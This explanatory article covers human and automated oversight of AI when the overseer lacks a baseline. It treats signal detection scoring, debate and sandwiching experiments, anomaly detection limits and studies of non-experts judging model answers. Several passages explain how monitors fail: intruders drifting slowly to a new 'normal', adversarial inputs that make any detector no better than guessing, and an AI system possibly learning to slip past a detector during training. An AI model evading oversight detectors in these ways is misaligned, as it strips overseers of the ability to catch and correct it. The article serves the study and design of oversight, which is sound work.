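# Overseeing AI without a baseline for what is normal

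## What a baseline is and how an overseer uses it

Overseeing AI means checking what an AI system produces or does, and stepping in when something has gone wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. In general, an overseer may be a person or an automated system, so long as it can accept, reject or report what the AI has done. It also needs a baseline, which is knowledge of what is correct or usual, to compare the AI's work with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as observing a system against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds, legal standards or the norms of a profession.

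Suppose a shop owner who has never written code asks an AI for a booking program. The AI returns several hundred lines of code and says the program is ready. The owner can see that the pages load and that a test booking goes through, but not whether the program is safe to run. Because the owner can't read code, a line that exposes customers' phone numbers looks no stranger than one that protects them.

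Many people now build software by describing what they want in ordinary language and leaving most of the code to a model, a practice called vibe coding. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), experienced developers may be able to inspect the result, but people with little programming knowledge may have difficulty finding its vulnerabilities. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups agreed about equally that AI-written code can look right and hide deeper problems. Non-developers were more likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code, and the only people who reported never checking code before use were non-developers. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked. These habits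 are self-reported, and coding experience seems to matter more than which group someone belongs to. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had been coding, time spent coding without AI predicted checking and group membership no longer did.

The shop owner may well suspect that code of this sort is often flawed, but that doesn't establish whether this program is. Running the program tests whether it works, but not whether it is safe. Approving it on that basis is deference, which means accepting the AI's answer because the owner has no independent way to assess it.

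### Four kinds of baseline

The most direct baseline is a correct answer. A marker who knows that the solution to an exam problem is 17 can reject a candidate's 19 without being able to solve the problem. Researchers call a correct answer given to a grader a reference answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides long, expert-verified solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, along with flawed solutions whose specific errors are annotated. The annotations matter because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and someone checking the judge's verdict against only an answer key would count that as a success.

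An overseer can use a record of ordinary behaviour without knowing what correct behaviour is. The research institute SRI built an intrusion detector called NIDES that learns what is normal for each user, group and remote machine on a computer network, and flags activity that departs significantly from it. If an account has opened a handful of files a day for months and then copies ten thousand in one night, the detector can raise an alarm whatever the files contain. The past activity is its reference set, meaning the cases it treats as normal. Its verdict is weaker than the marker's, though, because finding that something is unusual only gives somebody a reason to investigate.

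Doctors and nurses often need a narrower baseline, the usual state of one person. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, a chart that turns vital signs into points. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), staff can ask a colleague or relative whether the patient is more confused than usual. New confusion scores 3 points and calls for urgent assessment. If the assessors conclude that the confusion is usual for the patient, the score goes back to normal. The College's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) also uses a separate oxygen scale for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, a condition in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. A blood oxygen level of 90% scores 3 on the standard scale and 0 on theirs, because doctors aim for 88–92% in these patients.

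The last kind of baseline is a base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. It gives no information about the particular case, but it affects how much evidence an overseer should want before accepting. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with human judges in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer exactly half the time, so a judge who heard only which answer the adviser favoured learned nothing. The judges in *Confirmation bias* (2025) worked with an AI known to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its recommendation alone was some reason to accept, although "most" could mean six times in ten or ninety-nine in a hundred. The shop owner has, at best, a base rate.

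### Where a baseline can be missing

The shop owner lacks knowledge of a domain. The marketing and sales staff in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) partly lacked it too. Virk and Liu asked them to find flaws in an AI's analyses of sales data, showing them a plain-language account of each method but hiding the code. They warned the staff repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the best performers. The staff still missed critical flaws. They also evidently didn't always use the baseline they had, since most missed a less serious flaw that took only marketing knowledge to spot: an analysis of sales peaks had left out the holidays.

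An overseer can also know a subject thoroughly but know nothing about the person asking. The same question about how long one can safely go without food is unremarkable from someone preparing for a religious fast and worrying from someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for cases in which risk emerges over time, through subtle or evolving cues. In such cases, the earlier messages partly make up for not knowing the person.

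An overseer may also lack a baseline for the situation. Suppose an AI agent has managed a company's backups for a year and, on the day the company moves to a new data centre, deletes a full set of them. The engineer on duty knows backups and the company, and has a year of logs. But none of the logs covers a move, so they don't show whether deleting the old copies is a sensible last step or a disaster. Gaube and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as AI systems act more independently, since that can produce anomalies nobody has met before. They also list mismatches between training conditions and conditions of use among the cues an overseer should be able to see.

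An overseer without a baseline still reaches a verdict by relying on some default. Under the Royal College of Physicians' hospital guidance, staff who cannot tell whether a patient's confusion is new assume that it is until someone confirms otherwise. The College accepts some needless assessments so that staff miss fewer deteriorating patients. A shop owner who runs the program and hopes it works has chosen the opposite default, probably without realizing it.

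### Failures with other causes

Oversight also fails for other reasons, which need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. A missing baseline usually causes failure at the third step. The shop owner, for example, has the cues available because all of the program's code is on the screen.

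A lack of time or attention harms oversight at the second step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the developer site Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They presumably knew as much about commands at the end as at the beginning, so a better reference manual would not have helped them much.

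Weak reasoning is hard to distinguish from missing knowledge, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* partly to separate the two. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In some tasks, the advising models had read an article that the judging model could not see. In others, such as mathematics, both sides had the same information, but the judge was often a less capable model. Giving the judge the article would close the gap in knowledge, but nothing short of the answer itself would make up for a gap in reasoning ability. An overseer of a very capable AI will often face both gaps at once.

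The most awkward case is a wrong baseline held with confidence, because someone who lacks a baseline may notice and ask for help, but someone with a wrong one gets no such warning. One of Virk and Liu's participants objected that an analysis should have used more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of ordinary practice. A more dangerous version of this mistake occurs in hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians found that staff often put patients with chronic lung disease on the special oxygen scale without evidence that they had the condition it is meant for, so that a reading of 90% scores 0 where it should score 3. Automated detectors can also acquire wrong baselines by themselves. In slides on NIDES, SRI pointed out that abuse is "normal" for insiders who habitually misuse their access, and that an intruder can defeat the detector by moving slowly to a new norm.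 The possible remedies included group profiles, which compare a user with similar users as well as with that user's own past.

### Scoring an overseer

Two rates describe how well an overseer tells bad cases from good ones. The hit rate is the share of bad cases the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases flagged. Both depend on the threshold, which is how suspicious the overseer must be before raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold flags more bad cases but also more good ones. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) faced this choice when designing its score. Too sensitive a trigger would cause "alert fatigue" and overwhelm the response teams, while too insensitive a trigger would mean the teams never responded.

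Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the overseeing of AI, separates the threshold from the overseer's skill. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put the distinction plainly. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion, written c, is where the overseer draws the line between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve:

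d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to raise the alarm. An overseer with no usable baseline has a d′ of zero. It can't tell good cases from bad ones, so its hit rate equals its false alarm rate wherever it sets the threshold.

The following invented example has three reviewers, each checking the same 1,000 programs, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Reviewer A, who approves everything | Reviewer B, who is slow to flag | Reviewer C, who is quick to flag |
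|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs flagged (of 100) | 0 | 60 | 78 |
| Safe programs flagged (of 900) | 0 | 90 | 198 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 900 | 870 | 780 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The reviewer who never looks has the highest plain accuracy. B and C are equally skilled, with a d′ of about 1.5 each, and differ only in threshold (c is 0.51 for B and 0 for C). Accuracy hides the same difference in AI overseers, as Chen and colleagues found. One model's rejection rate for correct answers rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts attached to the answers grew more detailed, while the errors that the models caught barely changed.

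Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the agreement between two sets of verdicts and e is the agreement expected by chance, then kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e). Reviewer B flags 15% of the programs, and 10% are unsafe. Flagging 15% at random would match the truth in 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 78% of cases. B matches it in 87%, so kappa is 0.09 / 0.22, or 0.41. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance, which is Reviewer A's score. Kappa doesn't measure only skill, since B and C score differently, and it also shifts with the base rate. Researchers also use kappa to compare two graders when the true answers are unknown. In that case it measures only agreement, and two graders who share a wrong baseline will agree very well.

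### Methods for overseeing a more capable AI

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as providing supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. At that point the overseer can no longer count on knowing the right answer.

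In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, the person or model that gives the verdict. Each can point out the flaws in the other's case. The method rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael and colleagues put it.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate, usually with a 50% chance that the AI is arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, which may teach an AI to sound truthful to people who cannot tell whether it is.

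An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It works far faster than a human reviewer, but it has its own biases. Chen and colleagues list sensitivity to the order and length of answers, a preference for its own output and a tendency to agree with a stated view. Some experiments also use a weak AI judge in place of a human one.

Testing any of these methods is difficult because the experimenter needs to know whether the overseer got it right. The usual solution is "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues use the example of non-clinicians who try, without consulting a clinician or a medical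 text, to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) expresses the outcome as the gap between what the model does under non-expert supervision and what it does under expert supervision.

In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer key of a multiple-choice test. That made the work cheaper, but they couldn't tell how well an expert would have done with the same model. Whether the answers come from experts or a key, someone has to have the correct ones and keep them from the overseer, which limits sandwiching to questions that people can already answer.

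## What can be detected without knowing what is normal

An overseer with neither correct answers nor a trusted record of ordinary behaviour may still have plenty of data. A company that runs an AI agent can log everything the agent does, even if nobody has marked which runs were fine. Unsupervised anomaly detection tries to find the bad cases in such unmarked data.

Its standard model treats the log as a mixture. Two processes write records, a normal one and an anomalous one. Each record comes from the anomalous process with probability λ and from the normal process with probability 1 − λ. Let p_normal(x) be how likely the normal process is to produce a record like x, and p_anom(x) the same for the anomalous process. The log as a whole then follows

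p_full(x) = (1 − λ) × p_normal(x) + λ × p_anom(x)

If the anomalous process is the harmful one, λ is the base rate. The overseer sees only records from p_full. With enough of them, the overseer can estimate p_full very precisely but still can't work out its two parts from that estimate alone, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out either number.

### Opposite explanations of the same records

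Suppose the log holds 1,000 runs, and the overseer plots each one by how long it took and how many files it changed. On the plot, 950 runs scatter widely and 50 sit in a tight cluster. The cluster might be a fault that keeps repeating itself amid varied, ordinary work. It might also be a nightly backup, the only job the agent was supposed to do, in which case the 950 scattered runs are all improper. If S is the distribution of the scattered runs and C that of the cluster, the two explanations are:

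- cluster anomalous (λ = 0.05): 0.95 × S + 0.05 × C
- scatter anomalous (λ = 0.95): 0.05 × C + 0.95 × S

These are the same sum, so each possible log has the same probability under both explanations. A million more runs would make the estimates of S and C more precise but would not favour either explanation.

Assuming that anomalies are rare doesn't determine which runs are anomalous. Most people would reject the idea that 95% of the runs are anomalous, since anomalies ought to be rare, but the overseer could instead call the 50 outermost scattered runs anomalous and count the cluster and the other 900 runs as normal. Then λ is 0.05 again and the total still hasn't changed.

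Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, make this argument with a similar picture of a dense cluster and some loose points. They start from the known result that general mixtures are unidentifiable, meaning that different components can add up to the same total. They conclude that the problem is undecidable without a prior, which is an assumption about what the anomalies are like. A detector still returns an answer because its design already contains such an assumption. In their example, a simple model would probably give the cluster the higher anomaly score, while a more flexible model would fit the cluster and flag the loose points. So whoever chooses the size of the model also chooses what counts as anomalous, perhaps without noticing.

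Their experiments with images of handwritten digits show how much this can matter. In one test, they removed 90% of the zeros and randomly assigned wrong labels to the remaining 600 or so, which made the zeros a small cluster of anomalies. In another, the anomalies were digits that a weak classifier had misread. One detector predicted each digit's label and flagged digits whose labels were unexpected. The other, an autoencoder, compressed and rebuilt each image and flagged those it rebuilt badly. With 800 guesses, the label predictor found nearly 500 of the zeros and the autoencoder found 30. Only the autoencoder did well on the misread digits. The wrong labels probably helped the label predictor somewhat with the zeros, but neither detector did well on both tests.

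A perfect description of normal behaviour would rule out the swap between cluster and scatter, but the overseer still couldn't tell how many runs are bad, as Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*. Suppose the overseer knows that S is normal. The log is consistent with 95% of runs being normal and 5% bad. It is equally consistent with 90% being normal and 10% coming from a bad process that produces the cluster half the time and normal-looking runs the other half. To exclude the second possibility, the overseer has to assume irreducibility, which here means that no share of the bad process's runs follows the same distribution as normal runs. This is guaranteed if there is some kind of normal case that the bad process never produces.

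Zhu and colleagues describe real problems where irreducibility fails. In the search for radioactive material, for example, background radiation typically covers all the energies the material emits, and more. Methods that assume irreducibility in such cases will overestimate the share of the known component. An overseer who uses them with normal work as the known component will underestimate how much of the rest is bad.

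### What practical detectors assume

Detectors that work without a definition of normal rely on anomalies being rare, scattered or far from most of the data, and often on all three.

The most common assumption is that anomalies are rare. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), a paper on unsupervised detection, assumes that the anomalous share is between zero and one half, which rules out the story in which 950 of the 1,000 runs are improper. If anomalies are very rare, the overseer can treat the whole log as approximately normal and use it as a reference set. The assumption fails when something was wrong from the start. *BAAF* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, mentions a manufacturing fault that affects all or most of the samples while engineers are collecting training data. A detector that learned from those samples would treat the fault as normal and might well flag the first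 sound part it inspected.

The assumption that anomalies are scattered is easier to miss. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that several well-known methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to appear anywhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a record x is anomalous is λ × p_anom(x) / p_full(x). If p_anom has the same value u everywhere, this becomes λu / p_full(x), so the emptier the region around a record, the more likely the record is to be anomalous. The overseer can then rank every run by suspicion without knowing λ or anything more about the anomalies. But when anomalies cluster, they create a dense region, and *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that density-based detectors can then fail. If the 50 near-identical runs in the log were a repeated attack, such a detector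 would rate them among the least suspicious.

The simplest detector measures how far each record is from a typical one, on the assumption that anomalies lie far from the bulk of the data. Strictly speaking, it finds outliers, which are rare products of the normal process. An anomaly comes from a different process, whether or not it looks unusual. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a dog among cats is an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare breed) is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty, meaning that normal itself has changed. Judged pixel by pixel, a white cat can resemble a dog more than it resembles other cats. Ruff and colleagues use one word for anomalies, outliers and novelties because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. This is a problem for an overseer, who needs to tell them apart. When the agent from the previous section deletes a full set of backups on the day of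 a move, a detector can show that the deletion is far from anything in the logs, but not whether it is an anomaly or a novelty.

Distance also fails when somebody is trying to blend in, as intruders and dishonest insiders do. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) discuss this case in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* and test how well the usual assumptions hold. They built 25,685 test sets, mostly from 19 real datasets, and knew which records in each set came from a different process. They varied how rare, how clustered and how distinctive the anomalies were, and ran eight detectors on each set. One of their measures was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal record, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

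On 41% of the test sets, none of the eight detectors did significantly better than a random ranking. This rose from 28% where anomalies were easiest to tell from normal records to 75% where they were hardest. After Emmott and colleagues discarded the sets on which every detector failed, the best detector averaged an AUC of about 0.75, and about 0.68 when the anomalies were strongly clustered. Its AUC was on average only about 11% higher than that of a trivial rule that scores each record by its distance from the mean. Two of the eight detectors did worse than this rule.

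Emmott and colleagues deliberately made some of the sets unfairly hard, so the 41% figure doesn't predict how often detectors fail in practice. Their finding that the dataset explained much more of the variation in results than the detector did is probably more useful to an overseer. It suggests that a better algorithm is a poor substitute for knowing whether its assumptions fit the data.

### Bad cases in the reference set

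Learning from supposedly normal cases avoids much of this trouble if they really are normal. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an industrial machine that has already begun to deteriorate, unnoticed, when engineers record what they take to be its normal behaviour. They call the share of undetected anomalies in the data the contamination rate.

Contamination could in principle cause errors of any kind. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that it usually costs hits. They studied a method that gives each case a score for strangeness and compares a new case with n reference cases:

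p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.01. At that level, if the reference set is clean, at most 1% of good cases will set off an alarm, whatever the bad cases look like. This guarantee is valuable to an overseer who knows nothing about the bad cases, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any of them.

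With a reference set of 999 cases and a level of 0.01, a new case sets off an alarm only if no more than nine reference cases score at least as high. If 20 of the 999 are bad cases that nobody noticed, all with high scores, a new bad case that scores below ten of them does not set off an alarm, because the old bad cases make its score look normal.

Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six collections of images, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. (The last column compares a clean reference set with the contaminated one.)

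| Share of bad cases in the reference set | Actual false alarm rate | Hit rate with a clean set instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times as high |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times as high |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times as high |

When one reference case in twenty was bad, the detector caught only about half of what it could have. An overseer would find this hard to notice, because a well-behaved system would also produce fewer alarms.

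The effect reverses if bad cases tend to get lower scores than good ones, which can happen when the detector is poor or when someone has designed the bad cases to look normal. Contamination may then push false alarms above the target. Deleting the strangest cases from the reference set also raises false alarms, because it removes unusual good cases along with the bad ones. At 5% contamination, this raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%. Having a person label just the 50 strangest cases, and deleting only the bad ones, recovered most of the lost hits without that increase.

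### How many alarms are right

Suppose the overseer somehow gets an excellent detector, with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. How far to trust an alarm still depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The table applies this to a million cases.

| | 1 case in 100 is bad | 1 case in 10,000 is bad |
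|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 10,000 | 100 |
| Bad cases flagged | 9,900 | 99 |
| Good cases flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 1% |

The same detector's alarms are right half the time in one setting and almost never in the other. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded from this kind of calculation that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, contrary to earlier belief. Emmott and colleagues cite estimates that in many security applications between one case in 100,000 and one in a million is bad. At those rates, between about one alarm in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would be right. For half its alarms to be right when one case in 10,000 is bad, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%.

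An overseer who knew H and F exactly could work out the base rate from the share of all cases flagged, which is 1.98% in the left-hand column and 1.01% in the right-hand one. But measuring F requires cases that are certainly good, and an overseer without a baseline doesn't have them. If the overseer knows only that the detector catches 99% of bad cases and flags 1.01% of all cases, F could, for example, be 1% with one case in 10,000 bad, so that 1% of alarms are right. F could also be 0.02% with one case in 100 bad, so that 98% of alarms are right. Investigating a few dozen alarms would show which is true, but only if the investigator can recognize a bad case on inspection.

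### When detection is learnable

Some researchers have asked whether any method could detect unfamiliar cases in general. They usually study out-of-distribution detection, which is an easier problem than the unmarked log. The learner gets as many clean examples of normal cases as it needs, and must then pick out unfamiliar cases from a mixture. Detection is learnable for a family of possible situations if a single method, given enough examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in each situation.

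Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no single method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases across every possible situation. The obstacle is that normal and unfamiliar cases can produce the same record. The best verdict on such a record depends on how common unfamiliar cases are, which can't be learned from normal examples.

Detection can be impossible even without overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a family of situations in which every number between 0 and 1 is normal except one. The learner sees only normal examples, and even after a million of them, any of the infinitely many unseen numbers could be the bad one. A single bad example would identify it. They also show that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in all situations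 without overlap, where α is the share of unfamiliar cases. If α is 1%, that limit is 0.99%. A detector that never flags anything has an error of 1%, so in the worst case learning from normal examples lowers the error by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Garov and Chaudhuri then add conditions and work out which of them rescue detection. In the table, normal and unfamiliar cases never overlap.

| Further condition | Do enough normal examples eventually suffice? | Can one say in advance how many? |
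|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates normal from unfamiliar cases | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| The density of normal cases, or of unfamiliar ones, is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| The normal region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and normal cases have a continuous density | Yes | No |

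The simplest method applies under the gap condition, where unfamiliar cases are always more than a distance τ from normal ones. The detector accepts everything within τ of a normal example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as examples fill the normal region. If the normal region is convex, the detector can accept everything that lies between examples it has seen. This fails if nearly all normal cases lie on the region's edge. For example, any finite number of points on a circle form a polygon, which misses almost all of the circle itself. A continuous density prevents normal cases from concentrating on the edge.

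Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, found the exact condition under which a closely related task can be learned. In this task, the learner sees only members of a category and must choose its rule from a fixed family. If the learner saw both members and non-members, the family would only need a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. With members only, the family must also satisfy uniform exterior separability. Roughly, for any set of examples, there must be a limited list of rules that fit them, and any case the examples don't force the rules to accept must be accepted by only a few rules on the list. Intervals on a line meet this condition. After seeing 3 and 9, the learner can choose the interval from 3 to 9, which contains only numbers that every interval fitting the examples must contain. The "every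 number except one" family has a VC dimension of only 1 but fails the condition, because each of its rules accepts almost everything.

Fang and colleagues draw the practical moral that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

### Are real data kinder than the worst case?

Practitioners do not need a detector that works in every possible situation. Detectors of unfamiliar data do reasonably well on many benchmarks, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that this may be because real data have helpful properties, such as gaps. Many standard statistical distributions are also smooth enough for Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results to apply. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the normal ones in both subject and style.

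The reply is correct that an impossibility theorem about a family of situations shows only that no method works in all of them. A given method may still work on the data at hand, and it may well do so for a camera that checks screws for scratches. But the overseer has to know that the data suit the method, and that is itself knowledge about what normal and bad cases look like. The method that relies on a gap, for instance, needs the value of τ beforehand. People who build benchmarks can check such things because they know which cases are normal and which are bad. Real data are also not reliably easy. In tests by Emmott and colleagues, the real datasets were generally harder than an artificial one made for comparison.

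The reply is weakest where bad cases adapt to the detector. *GradPCA* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to neural networks, proves that for any detector and any normal distribution, some distribution of unfamiliar cases makes the detector no better than guessing. Random faults in a machine are unlikely to follow that distribution. But an intruder who can find out what the detector accepts has good reason to aim for it, and an AI system might gradually move towards it if its training rewarded behaviour that got past the detector.

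Even a few known bad cases can help with detection, as they would for the learner looking for one bad number. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a simple detector trained with labels on a tenth of the data could match or beat complex detectors trained without labels.

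## Experiments with people judging AI outside their own field

An anomaly detector has no information about what its records mean, but a person judging an AI's answer can at least ask questions, follow an argument and notice a contradiction, even in an unfamiliar field. Since 2022, several research groups have tested how far these general abilities make up for missing knowledge. Most of their experiments are forms of sandwiching, in which the experimenters have the correct answers and the judges do not.

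### A person and a model together

In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant, built on a language model with 52 billion parameters, and two sets of hard questions with four options each. One set came from MMLU, whose exam questions often need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

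| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who worked with the model beat the model's best score by about ten percentage points on both sets, and their own unaided scores by more. Participants described ways of cross-examining the model that need no knowledge of the subject. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent. If these tactics produced the gain, they could help people oversee AI in unfamiliar fields.

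The experiment was small, with five people on each set. Bowman and colleagues left out the best scorer in each group because those two people already outperformed the model without help, and the experiment was about overseers who didn't. They also revealed the correct answer after every question. This probably taught the participants little about the subjects, but it could teach them about the model. They did come to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic, which would be harder to learn without an answer key. Even with this feedback, the participants were too confident. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

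### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Gabriel Recchia and six co-authors reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations in *Confirmation bias*, whose final version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They suggest that some of the gain on MMLU may be explained by a much simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

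Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions. The model is right on a fraction a of those questions and on a fraction r of the rest. Then

model alone = k × a + (1 − k) × r

person with model = k × 1 + (1 − k) × r

gain = k(1 − a)

If k is 0.2 and a is 0.75, the gain is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points. It falls to 1 point when a is 0.95 and to 0.2 points when a is 0.99. The fraction r cancels out because the person accepts every answer outside their own knowledge, right or wrong. So the pair can outperform both the person and the AI even though the person cannot judge unfamiliar answers at all.

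A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the entire MMLU result. If people guess at random among four options when they don't know the answer, a score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was right on 57.2% of questions, whether or not people knew the answers, the strategy would add 0.43 × 0.428, or about 18 points, for a total of 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%, though the match is this close partly by luck. People and models tend to find the same questions easy, which would make the gain smaller, while participants who asked the model to reason step by step probably got better answers than it gave when asked directly.

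The transcripts suggest the same conclusion but don't establish it. Participants who ended up with the right answer to an MMLU question had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best on questions about which they sent no messages. This pattern could arise because people consulted the model only when they didn't know the answer, or because harder questions led to longer conversations.

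Current models answer exam questions far more accurately than the 2022 model did, so the possible gain from this strategy is much smaller. If a model's errors were spread evenly across questions the person can and can't answer, the person would still catch a share k of them, however rare they became. But a better model's remaining errors will probably be mostly on questions that few people can answer, and the person catches none of those.

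On QuALITY, Recchia's team found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, so deferring selectively would not have helped much, yet people gained ten points there too. They had the story on the screen, and participants described asking the model for a quotation and then searching the text for it. This is the experiment's best evidence of real checking, and it comes from the task where people had a text to check the model against.

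### Questioning a model about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia's team then ran a preliminary experiment in which selective deference would help little. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, and could question a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

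Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With two options per question, a score of 55% implies that people knew about a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, they would have scored 77.5%.

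Participants fell short because they often overruled the model when it was right. The model was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of these, a hit rate of 37.5%. To finish at 71% overall, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which is better than chance. But because correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, the false alarms lowered accuracy by about 13 points, while the hits raised it by only about 9.

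Even the hits overstate what the participants could detect. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model argued for the right answer this time, and the participant only had to believe it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible tactic for someone who doesn't know the subject, but it would probably fail if the model was mistaken or lying without contradicting itself.

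Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, which amounts to a single-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the model's own answer was wrong, however, the people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The effect is plausible, though, because an argument for the other side gives people a reason to doubt an answer they would otherwise have no grounds to question.

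The same people were worse calibrated: their stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well. Their Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). This is not necessarily a point against showing both arguments, because good calibration can come from deference. An overseer who gives every answer from a 75%-accurate model a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good answers from bad ones.

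### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

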